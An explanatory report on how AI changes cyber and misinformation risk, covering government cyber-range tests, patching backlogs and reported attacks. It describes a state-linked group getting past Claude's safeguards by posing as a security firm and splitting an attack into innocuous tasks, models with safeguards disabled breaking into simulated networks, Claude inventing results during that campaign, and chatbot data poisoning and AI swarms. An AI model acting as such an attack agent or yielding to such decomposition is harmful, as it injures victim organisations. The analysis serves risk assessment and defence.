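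AI lets skilled attackers make more attempts. A ransomware gang has a limited number of competent members, and a small clinic that could pay $20,000 may not be worth two weeks of their time. It becomes worth attacking once software does the work. In a British government test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra completed a simulated break-in at a median cost of $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Organised criminals probably gain most from this. The NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-driven attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

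AI can also make each attempt more likely to succeed, by finding a flaw that nobody has reported or by writing an email that seems to come from the hospital's IT department. In 2024, NCSC analysts already thought that AI was helping attackers with reconnaissance and social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Moderately skilled attackers have the most to gain, because the best state hackers already succeed often and beginners need more than a well-written email.

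Finally, AI can help attackers break into larger or better-defended targets. Breaking into a power company's control systems takes money, patience and specialist knowledge, so this help is most useful to governments and the richest criminal groups. ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK* quotes the NCSC's view that only "highly capable state actors" will have the resources to build their own offensive models, while everyone else uses off-the-shelf ones. In November 2026, the NCSC warned in *Cyber chief* that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

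Governments are the groups most able to shut down a country's power grid, and they have reason to fear retaliation. Ransomware gangs need victims who can still pay. These restraints have probably prevented more disasters than good security has, although that is hard to prove. AI could weaken these restraints by giving something like a government's abilities to a group that wants destruction for its own sake.

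The four effects multiply, so if AI doubled the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the success rate and the harm per success, total harm would rise sixteenfold. But even that increase would not be a single disaster if the harm were spread over unconnected victims.

### What turns many attacks into one disaster

When thousands of organisations run the same software, one flaw can expose all of them on the same day. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a flaw that its Mythos Preview model found in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. wolfSSL's developers have fixed it.

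Damage also spreads between services that depend on one another. Water companies need electricity for their pumps, hospitals need both water and electricity, and a pharmacy whose payment system is down may have to turn customers away even though nobody has attacked the pharmacy. Nearly half of the breaches in Verizon's study involved a third party such as a supplier, and such involvement had risen 60% in a year.

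Some malicious programs copy themselves from machine to machine without further instructions. If every infected computer infects one more every ten minutes, the total passes a million in under three and a half hours. Few organisations can repair their computers that fast. An AI-driven version could in principle try a different flaw on each machine instead of relying on the few its author built in. But it would be harder to run, since most infected machines lack the computing power for a capable model, and defenders could block its calls to a model running elsewhere.

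The speed of repair determines how long the damage lasts. A hospital can use paper records for a day, but after three weeks without its computers it will have cancelled thousands of appointments.

NotPetya, the most expensive cyberattack on record, met all four conditions. In June 2017 Russian military hackers slipped it into an update for an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It spread by itself, partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed three months earlier and partly with passwords stolen from infected computers. It looked like ransomware, but paying achieved nothing because the program could not restore the files.

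The attack targeted Ukraine but spread through the networks of multinational companies that did business there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. A White House assessment put the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. In *Pirates without Borders* (2023), the economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva found that the attack also cut the profits of the victims' customers, which brought the total loss to about four times the initial loss.

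In July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, when it sent its customers a faulty update. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand, one at a time. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The fault reached all these machines through CrowdStrike's own update system, without any malicious code spreading from one machine to another.

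### How much damage have cyber disasters done so far?

The worst cyber disasters so far have cost around $10 billion, or about one eight-thousandth of the world's economic output in 2017. Two months after NotPetya, Hurricane Harvey did roughly $125 billion of damage in the United States. Neither NotPetya nor the CrowdStrike failure is known to have killed large numbers of people, and most victims were working again within weeks.

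This record supports some scepticism. A former head of the NCSC told Computer Weekly that there had been "a lot of hype in the past" about ever more catastrophe. The former official was most worried that new actors were gaining access to powerful tools.

But neither case shows the most damage a cyberattack could do. CrowdStrike published repair instructions the same day, whereas an attacker with the same reach could have wiped the disks. NotPetya was meant to be destructive, but it relied on a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed, so up-to-date machines had at least partial protection. A similar attack that used an unfixed flaw and hit power and hospitals at the same time could do far more damage, though how much more is a guess because nobody has seen one.

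### The case that AI favours defenders

AI could help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Paul Chichester, an NCSC official quoted in Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*, says that frontier models are finding flaws in government systems that would once have taken people weeks or months to find.

The largest attempt to give defenders a head start is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. On April 7, 2026, the company gave its Mythos Preview model to a group of mostly large American technology firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, while withholding it from the public. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits. By late May the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*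 (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 initial partners.

Finding flaws doesn't prove that anyone is safer, so Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, looked at what happened to them. Mosk compared firms that had early access with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The firms with access:

- more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed;
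- took no longer than before to fix the flaws people reported;
- saw the share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fall by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the programme.

Firms without access also benefited unexpectedly. The participating companies were finding flaws before the independent researchers who earn money by reporting them. Researchers who had worked only on these companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software.

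The drop in the share of flaws exploited doesn't show that attacks became rarer. Mosk found that the number exploited did not change, and if a company discloses twice as many flaws while attackers exploit the same number as before, the share halves. The unchanged number is evidence against the common worry that publishing so many flaws would help attackers find more to exploit.

### The case that AI favours attackers

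Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. According to the summary of his argument in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an attacker's program gets a clear signal of whether a break-in worked, while defenders often have no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, but a failed defensive measure can break the system it was meant to protect. An AI agent that installs a faulty update on a hospital's network can do the same kind of damage as an attacker, so a person has to check each of the agent's actions.

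The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. It says that critical sectors find it hard to adopt AI security tools because there are no standard ways to check the tools' quality, while attackers don't have to wait for such standards.

Chismon's argument is convincing for networks in use but weaker for software under development. A company can let AI attack a copy of its program a thousand times and get the same clear signal that an attacker gets, without breaking anything. This may explain why Glasswing's partners gained so much from AI so quickly. A hospital that runs their software can't experiment on its emergency department in the same way.

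### How quickly do people repair flaws?

After a suspected software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, someone has to write a repair, called a patch, and every user has to install the patch. AI has sped up the search for flaws much more than it has sped up these later steps.

The backlog is easiest to see in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had used its models to find 37,966 candidate flaws in such software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94% to be real. The company had reported 5,087 to the software's maintainers, who had released patches for 629, or about one in eight. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic as early as May to slow down because they needed more time.

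VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is more critical. It counts only 217 fixes and says that attackers have used just two of the 442 published flaws it credits to Anthropic. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains that the two counts differ because VulnCheck left out patches that Anthropic's public ledger doesn't mark as fixed. It also points out that VulnCheck sells data on flaws. So few flaws may have been exploited because they were of little use to attackers, as VulnCheck suggests, or because defenders got to them first.

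VulnCheck has stronger evidence about the burden on maintainers. It reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe real vulnerabilities. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports much of the software behind websites, paused its security work for almost three weeks in the autumn. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, explains that unpaid volunteers do most of this work and that the pause was meant to show that taking a break is fine. No emergency came up during the pause, but a catastrophic flaw could be discovered while volunteers are away.

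Better checking of AI findings would help. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Anthropic now also offers free scans to open-source projects that ask for them (Anthropic, *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, 2026).

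Installing patches is the slowest part of fixing software flaws, and it matters most to the risk of catastrophe because attackers target software in use. In Verizon's study, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 a year earlier. They had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%. Verizon attributes the slower patching to the growing number of flaws, and its data end before AI added many more. The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, received more than a thousand security patches in one month this autumn, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

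A patch can make things worse for people who don't install it, because attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes. New Zealand's NCSC warns that AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and its first use in an attack. Its British counterpart now wants organisations to patch internet-connected systems within hours. In the United States, officials were considering cutting the deadline for federal agencies from about three weeks to three days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. An organisation that now takes 43 days to patch would have to change how it tests and approves almost everything to do it within hours.

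*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), a mathematical model of this race, shows why speeding up one step may not be enough. In one version of the model, attackers' activity stays under control only if it grows more slowly than both defenders' discovery of flaws and their patching. In the paper's numerical example, AI speeds up patching, but discovery becomes the bottleneck and the number of attacks grows without limit. The evidence from 2026 suggests that patching is the bottleneck instead, with many flaws discovered and too few repaired. The model doesn't measure how large the danger is, but it suggests that governments should judge progress by the slowest step.

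### Who gets left behind

The balance between attack and defence differs between organisations. A large software company with early access, its own security engineers and automatic updates is probably safer because of AI. A hospital with a fifteen-year-old scanner whose maker no longer issues patches is probably in more danger, since AI can find the scanner's flaws but nobody will fix them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) calls such under-resourced bodies "trailing-edge organisations", which face stronger attackers but can't absorb AI defences. The NCSC advises taking unsupported systems like the scanner off the internet, which doesn't require AI, but many hospitals can't afford to replace them.

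Early access helps these organisations only indirectly, through the safer software they eventually install, and the head start is short. Open-weight models trail the most advanced models by four to six months, according to KBY Technologies. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach the hacking ability of today's best models during 2027. Hospitals that need years to replace old equipment will not have finished by then.

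The same problem exists between countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* warns that a country can lose access to frontier AI through another government's decision, as Anthropic's customers did when Washington ordered the company to suspend two models in June. Mosk adds that the restricted release left Chinese and Russian firms without the same help finding their flaws. Keeping a powerful hacking tool from a rival's companies is understandable, but Chinese firms such as Lenovo and Huawei sell products worldwide, so some of the unrepaired flaws will be in other countries' offices and networks.

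## What do tests and incidents show about AI-enabled cyberattacks?

Until April 2026, no AI model had completed the British government's simulated attack on a small company network. By November, a newer model was breaking into a much better defended network on every attempt. Statistics on real cyberattacks have changed far less, and some have improved. Governments that rank cyberattacks among the most serious AI dangers are therefore relying heavily on tests, so it matters how well those tests reflect real attacks.

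### From puzzles to simulated networks

Researchers first measured AI models' hacking ability with "capture the flag" puzzles, which come from competitions for human hackers. A model gets one small system with a planted flaw and must prove it got in by finding a secret piece of text, the flag. The puzzles are cheap to run and easy to mark. But *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explained that they are simpler than real networks and poorly represent defenders who watch for intruders.

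The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, therefore began building cyber ranges, simulated computer networks on which researchers can test attack and defence safely. On a range, the model has to explore the network without being told which machine to attack first, find a password on one computer, discover that it works on another, and keep track of all this for hours.

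Ranges are much harder than puzzles because a model must succeed at every stage, as in a real attack, so the chances of success at each stage multiply. A model with a 94% chance of completing any single task will complete all 32 tasks only 14% of the time if it gets one try at each. With a 99% chance at each task, it finishes 72% of the time, and with 99.9% it almost always does. A few dozen puzzles aren't enough to reliably distinguish a 99% success rate from 99.9%, although that difference may determine whether a long attack works.

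Scores on individual tasks can greatly understate the difference between two models. The security company Irregular tested two OpenAI models on individual network-attack tasks, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives average success rates of 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra. On AISI's hardest range, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed.

Once the best models solve everything in a benchmark, it is saturated and can't measure further progress. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write a working attack for a given software flaw. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on an Italian company's blog, reports that the same model scored 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model's training data may have included the older ones.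 Either way, the 100% score is weak evidence of how the model would do against a newly discovered flaw.

### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, from looking around the network to taking it over. In AISI's tests, no model finished the attack for a long time, but the average number of completed steps rose from fewer than two for OpenAI's GPT-4o in August 2024 to almost ten for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, on the same computing budget.

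In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step AISI hack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10, according to gentic.news. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10, and it puts GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 instead of 2. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish, but too few for that discrepancy to mean much or to rank two models with similar success rates.

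Raising the success rate from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10 also takes less improvement than it seems to. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps to finish 3 times in 10, and about 98% to finish 6 times in 10. These figures are rough, because real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often try again, but they help explain why AI hacking seemed harmless for years and then improved within months.

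*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls The Last Ones the best available public proxy for this kind of ability, but not a direct estimate of how often criminals would succeed. Every run begins from the same fixed access to the network, so the range doesn't measure how likely an attacker is to get in by any particular route. A real attacker has to get in first and can choose how. For example, if a gang has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing (sending deceptive emails) and a separate 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw, its chance of getting in at all is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6), or 58%.

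### Zero Energy

AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes it as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company separates its corporate, management and research systems, each with its own accounts. It runs software that looks for malicious activity on each computer, encrypts or signs internal traffic, and reserves a special workstation for administrators.

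Most importantly, AISI didn't plant a way into Zero Energy, so the designers didn't know whether a route existed. A model that fails on The Last Ones, by contrast, has missed a route that the designers know exists.

Each model started on a computer with standard hacking tools but no login for the company's systems. AISI's only instruction was to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can often use in place of the password itself.

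| Model | The Last Ones | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 (3 of 10 in a later report) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10, later 6 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of infrastructure problems, according to KBY Technologies. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, but it might not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 80% would get the same result about 7% of the time. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, though.

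Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage. Its median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, and cost 61% less. AISI had spent five months on the range, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

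How the models succeeded may matter more than how fast they did it. They formed and tested hypotheses about the hardened services, and wrote or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. A model that does original security research stays useful to attackers after defenders have blocked the known techniques, unlike one that only repeats them.

### What the Zero Energy result leaves open

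AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test, so an ordinary customer who gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same task might get a refusal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the results don't describe the models as the public uses them. The results are closer to what someone could do after stealing a model or bypassing its safeguards.

The models also had a better starting position than AISI intended. A mistake in the router's settings let them make their traffic look as if it came from inside the network, so they could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face the internet. They still had no login and had to do the rest themselves, but they skipped part of the stage that outsiders often find hardest. As with The Last Ones, the test is therefore better evidence of what a model can do inside a network than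 of how it gets in.

The range had automatic protection on its computers, but no security team to notice an alert and disconnect a machine while the models worked. Some teams would have made more difference than others. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) describes an exercise in which a US government agency sent its own human hackers against two organisations at once, a government services body and a water company. Staff at one disconnected the affected machines within 20 minutes. Nobody responded at the other, where the hackers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The hackers took over the entire Windows network at both organisations.

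A model that spends 15 hours running experiments on a network probably generates a lot of activity that defenders could detect. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and using flaws, but barely better at evading detection, succeeding at 52% of those tasks compared with 51%. This suggests that AI is improving faster at breaking in than at staying hidden, which favours organisations that can afford to monitor their networks around the clock.

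Several smaller details also made the test easier:

- AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that makes it harder to steal logins from a computer's memory, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked the patches released since September 2026.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations use.
- The models only had to recover one password hash. They didn't have to keep their access or cause any damage.

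Some of these details would help a real defender and others would not. Real networks have forgotten old machines and users who click on bad links, and Zero Energy included neither. AISI describes its findings as a lower bound and expects that larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could attack many kinds of target but not "fully hardened" ones, while AISI says the same model solved a hardened network every time. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", which has no standard definition. The router mistake and the missing Windows protection could also explain some of the difference. For now, the evidence that frontier models can defeat good security comes from one range with known faults. There is much broader evidence that they can defeat ordinary security.

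Zero Energy also contains no machinery, and a catastrophic attack would probably involve power stations, pumps or factories. AISI has a separate range for industrial control systems, Cooling Tower, which the newer version of Mythos Preview solved in 3 of 10 attempts after every earlier model had failed. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment in an isolated laboratory run by the consultancy Booz Allen. In one test they got from a breached device at the edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells cybersecurity services, so it benefits from alarming results, and its laboratory equipment lacks the safety systems and watchful operators of many real plants. Still, results from two separate testers are evidence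 against the idea that industrial systems are too obscure for AI to attack.

### How Britain's cyber agency responded

On the day AISI published, the NCSC responded with a post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, that tells organisations to reconsider how much risk they are running. According to KBY Technologies, the agency considers any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier probably out of date. A hospital that decided two years ago to tolerate an old server because few criminals had the skill to attack it should review that decision.

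The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those without basic protections. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks, though detection helps only if someone acts on the alert.

Most of its advice is old: know what you have connected to the internet, use stronger logins, and practise recovering from an attack. Defenders therefore don't have to wait for a new invention, but organisations have been ignoring much of this advice for years. In November, the head of the agency, Richard Horne, complained that "for decades we have collectively got away with tech on the cheap" (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*).

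In the same review, the agency forecast that criminals were "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, as The IT Nerd (2026) reports in *UK warns AI-powered ransomware will likely target critical infrastructure by 2028*. The NCSC uses the British government's scale, in which "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%, so the forecast is unusually easy to check. It is also modest, because a gang that used AI-written malware to lock the billing system of one small water company would fulfil it.

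### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months. Mythos Preview first completed The Last Ones in April 2026, so on that estimate an equally capable open-weight model would have appeared between August and October. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so an open-weight model of equal capability would appear between March and May 2027.

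These dates come from simple arithmetic and could easily be wrong. Developers don't improve every ability at the same rate, and one of them could stop publishing its weights. The measured lag also varies by test. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares it with other models on ExploitBench. Two months of progress can raise a model's score on such a benchmark a great deal or hardly at all. After the leading model reaches 100%, the gap in scores can only narrow, even if the other models' real abilities are falling further behind. Repeated runs on ranges such as Zero Energy would give a better estimate of the lag.

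As AISI cautions, switching off GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards made the test less like public use. Doing the same to an equally capable open-weight model would make the test more realistic, because anyone who downloads such a model can remove its safeguards. Given the lag between closed and open-weight models, the Zero Energy result may describe public use in 2027 better than in 2026.

### Attacks by states and criminals

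The best-known real case is still the one Anthropic reported in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them.

People chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm and broke the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched the networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

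Outside researchers had doubts about Anthropic's account. Anthropic didn't publish the technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that would have let others check it. The first version also said the AI had made thousands of requests per second, which Anthropic later corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. China denied involvement. Anthropic also sells AI for cyber defence, so it has some interest in showing how powerful its model is, although the incident also embarrassed the company because its safeguards had failed.

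The 80–90% estimate is the weakest part of Anthropic's account, because it isn't clear what it is a percentage of. An AI model can scan a thousand machines while a person makes the one decision that determines whether the attack succeeds. Anthropic also said that Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the attackers had to check its work. The account is good evidence that a state-linked group tried to automate espionage, but weaker evidence that automation made the group much more successful.

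Two cases from early 2026 involve less skilled attackers. In February, Amazon's security researchers reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group had used commercial AI services to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The firewalls had weak passwords and login pages open to the internet, so the attackers didn't need new software flaws. AI helped them plan, write tools and work through a long list of targets. They usually failed against well-maintained networks and moved on.

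In the same month, the Israeli security company Gambit Security said that a hacker had used Claude to steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies. Some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a break-in, so this case is less certain than Amazon's.

In both cases, AI seems to have let a few people do what would otherwise take a larger team. This increases the danger, but it falls short of the disasters in which one flaw disables thousands of organisations at once. Martin reports that AI agents also broke into real systems over the summer during their makers' own security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. Nobody had intended an attack in those tests.

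The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that attackers were already using AI but that fully autonomous attacks were still limited, partly because models couldn't reliably carry out long sequences of steps. That was a fair description of the models of 2025, but in April Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones, so that technical limitation no longer applies to the best models. The finding is now mainly useful as a baseline for measuring change.

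### Have cyberattacks become more damaging?

If AI were already making cyberattacks much worse, we would expect more serious incidents, larger losses, or attackers using new flaws sooner. The available figures are mixed.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| British incidents that needed the NCSC's help | 429 (year to August 2025) | 337 (year to August 2026) |
| British incidents of national significance | 204 (year to August 2025) | 80 (year to August 2026) |
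| Share of breaches involving ransomware, in Verizon's annual study | 44% (previous edition) | 48% (latest edition) |
| Losses reported to the FBI | $12.5 billion (2023) | $16.6 billion (2024) |
| Average time from a patch to attackers' first use of the flaw, according to the security company Mandiant | 63 days (2018–19) | 5 days (2023) |

In the most recent and most surprising figures, the number of nationally significant incidents in Britain fell by more than half in the year when AI models became able to complete The Last Ones. This doesn't necessarily mean that Britain became safer, because the agency may have classified incidents differently and victims don't report everything. Totals also depend on what officials count. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports Horne as saying that critical infrastructure had faced 200 attacks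 linked to hostile states in the first five months of the year. Even so, the fall in incidents is hard to reconcile with a large wave of successful AI-driven attacks before September 2026.

The other figures are too old to show much about AI's effect on cyberattacks. Verizon's latest data end in October 2025, and the share of breaches involving ransomware had risen much faster the year before, from 32% to 44%. The FBI's total for reported losses rose by a third between 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much hacking. Much of that money went to fraudsters who persuaded people to make fake investments, which doesn't require hacking.

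Most of the drop in the time between patch and attack came too early to be a sign of AI's influence, though people often cite it as one. UKAuthority reports that this time had already fallen to days by the time the NCSC published its assessment of AI threats up to 2027. The agency expected AI to reduce it further. But an average of five days can't fall much more, so this measure is becoming less useful as a warning. More informative measures would be how many flaws attackers use within hours and how many organisations they hit before a patch is in place.

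In late September, Martin wrote that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC has since reported a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. These accounts can both be true, because the rise may have begun in the autumn, and because criminals who switch to AI tools increase the number of AI-driven attacks even if they attack no more often than before.

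Several things could explain why the damage has lagged so far behind the test results. The strongest models have safeguards, and their makers have restricted access to some of these models. Criminals need time to build new tools and learn which ones they can trust. Some of the harm may also not be recognized as AI-enabled, since a victim who finds an intruder in the network usually can't tell whether a person or a model wrote the commands.

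The simplest explanation is that attackers haven't needed the new abilities yet. Most successful break-ins still rely on unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and deceptive messages, according to NCSC figures reported by The IT Nerd. A gang that can enter a clinic's network with a stolen password has little reason to pay for a model that does original security research. That will change if defenders fix these common weaknesses, or if open-weight models make more difficult attacks almost as cheap.

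## How could AI-made misinformation cause large-scale harm?

Misinformation does harm only if people notice it and act on it, whereas a cyberattack can shut down a hospital regardless of what people believe. Most false stories go unnoticed or don't lead anyone to act. AI could lead people to notice and act on more of them, though the evidence is much stronger for some mechanisms than for others.

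### How AI helps people deceive

The best-known worry is that AI lets propagandists publish false stories in large volumes. A propagandist can have a model write a thousand versions of one story, then post them through many accounts until people read some of them. This works best on topics with little accurate information available. A few dozen false pages would have little effect on a search for a president's record, which returns thousands of reliable pages, but they could dominate a search for whether the water is safe in a particular small town, which may otherwise return almost nothing.

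Some propagandists seem to be filling the web with false text so that chatbots learn from it. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe this tactic, "LLM grooming", in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, an article in *Science*. They point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of clumsy websites that few people visit. That is reasonable circumstantial evidence that the network is aimed at chatbots, but it doesn't show how much they absorb.

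AI can also adapt its arguments to the person it is talking to. Unlike a leaflet, a chatbot can ask why someone distrusts a vaccine, answer that objection, and try another approach if the answer fails. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) doubt that AI will upend elections but accept that conversations with models can change minds. They suspect that models persuade mainly by supplying facts, which would favour the truth, though a model can also cherry-pick facts to support a dubious cause.

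Forged audio and video exploit trust in a particular person. The forger collects recordings of that person, generates a fake, sends it where the target would expect to hear from them, and hopes the target acts before checking. Someone used an imitation of US Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to try to get information from his counterparts, according to the Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes, nuclear weapons*.

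Forgers also target the public in wartime. Pro-Kremlin channels posted deepfake videos in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (Bern, 2026) shows that Russian sources have also used AI-made videos to claim territory that Russia's army has not captured.

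The newest mechanism is the swarm. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that:

- keep lasting identities and memories;
- pursue shared goals while varying what they write;
- adapt to people's reactions as they happen;
- need little human supervision;
- can work across several platforms.

Older botnets (groups of automated accounts) mostly repeat fixed messages, which makes them easier to detect than swarms. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about Africa, also distinguishes swarms from fake personas that people still direct. By that standard, an office that runs a thousand accounts posing as nurses has a swarm only if AI agents decide much of what the accounts post.

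A swarm would map a community, join it under many identities, test which messages get a response, and repeat the successful ones in different words. Members would then see what looks like many strangers agreeing, but agreement is strong evidence only when people judge independently. If strangers are right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and ten of them independently give the same answer, a reader who started with no opinion should put the odds that they are right at 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. If one operator runs all ten accounts, the reader has heard only one opinion, and the odds are at best 3 to 2.

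Schroeder and colleagues present these harms as conditional, and their main historical comparison could be used to argue for or against the risk. In 2016 Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter with human staff. Just 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute these limited results to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI could overcome. A sceptic would answer that strangers are hard to persuade, even if AI makes the attempt cheaper.

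The last mechanism is the liar's dividend, in which a guilty person escapes consequences by claiming that genuine evidence is fake. This doesn't require anyone to make a fake. It works if the person's supporters believe the claim and enough other people become unsure. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of the conflict in Sudan, treats this as a separate problem from deepfakes because it leads people to reject something true. Simon and Altay think AI adds little to this problem, since politicians have always denied embarrassing evidence and their supporters have often believed them.

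### A forged attack report in a military crisis

Most false stories do limited damage because people can check them later and change their minds. The danger is greater when someone has to act before checking and can't undo the action. Imagine two nuclear-armed states that are already close to war, and a forger who wants them to fight. For the forgery to start a war:

1. a fake video, order or satellite image has to reach officers, leaders or a frightened public;
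2. analysts have to take it seriously enough to include it in an early assessment;
3. leaders have to act on it before other evidence contradicts it;
4. the other side has to answer that real attack with one of its own.

The least certain step is that leaders would act before anyone exposed the fake. Armed forces have radar, satellites and often a direct line to the enemy, and their officers expect deception. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) describes how a Soviet warning system wrongly reported an American nuclear strike in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm.

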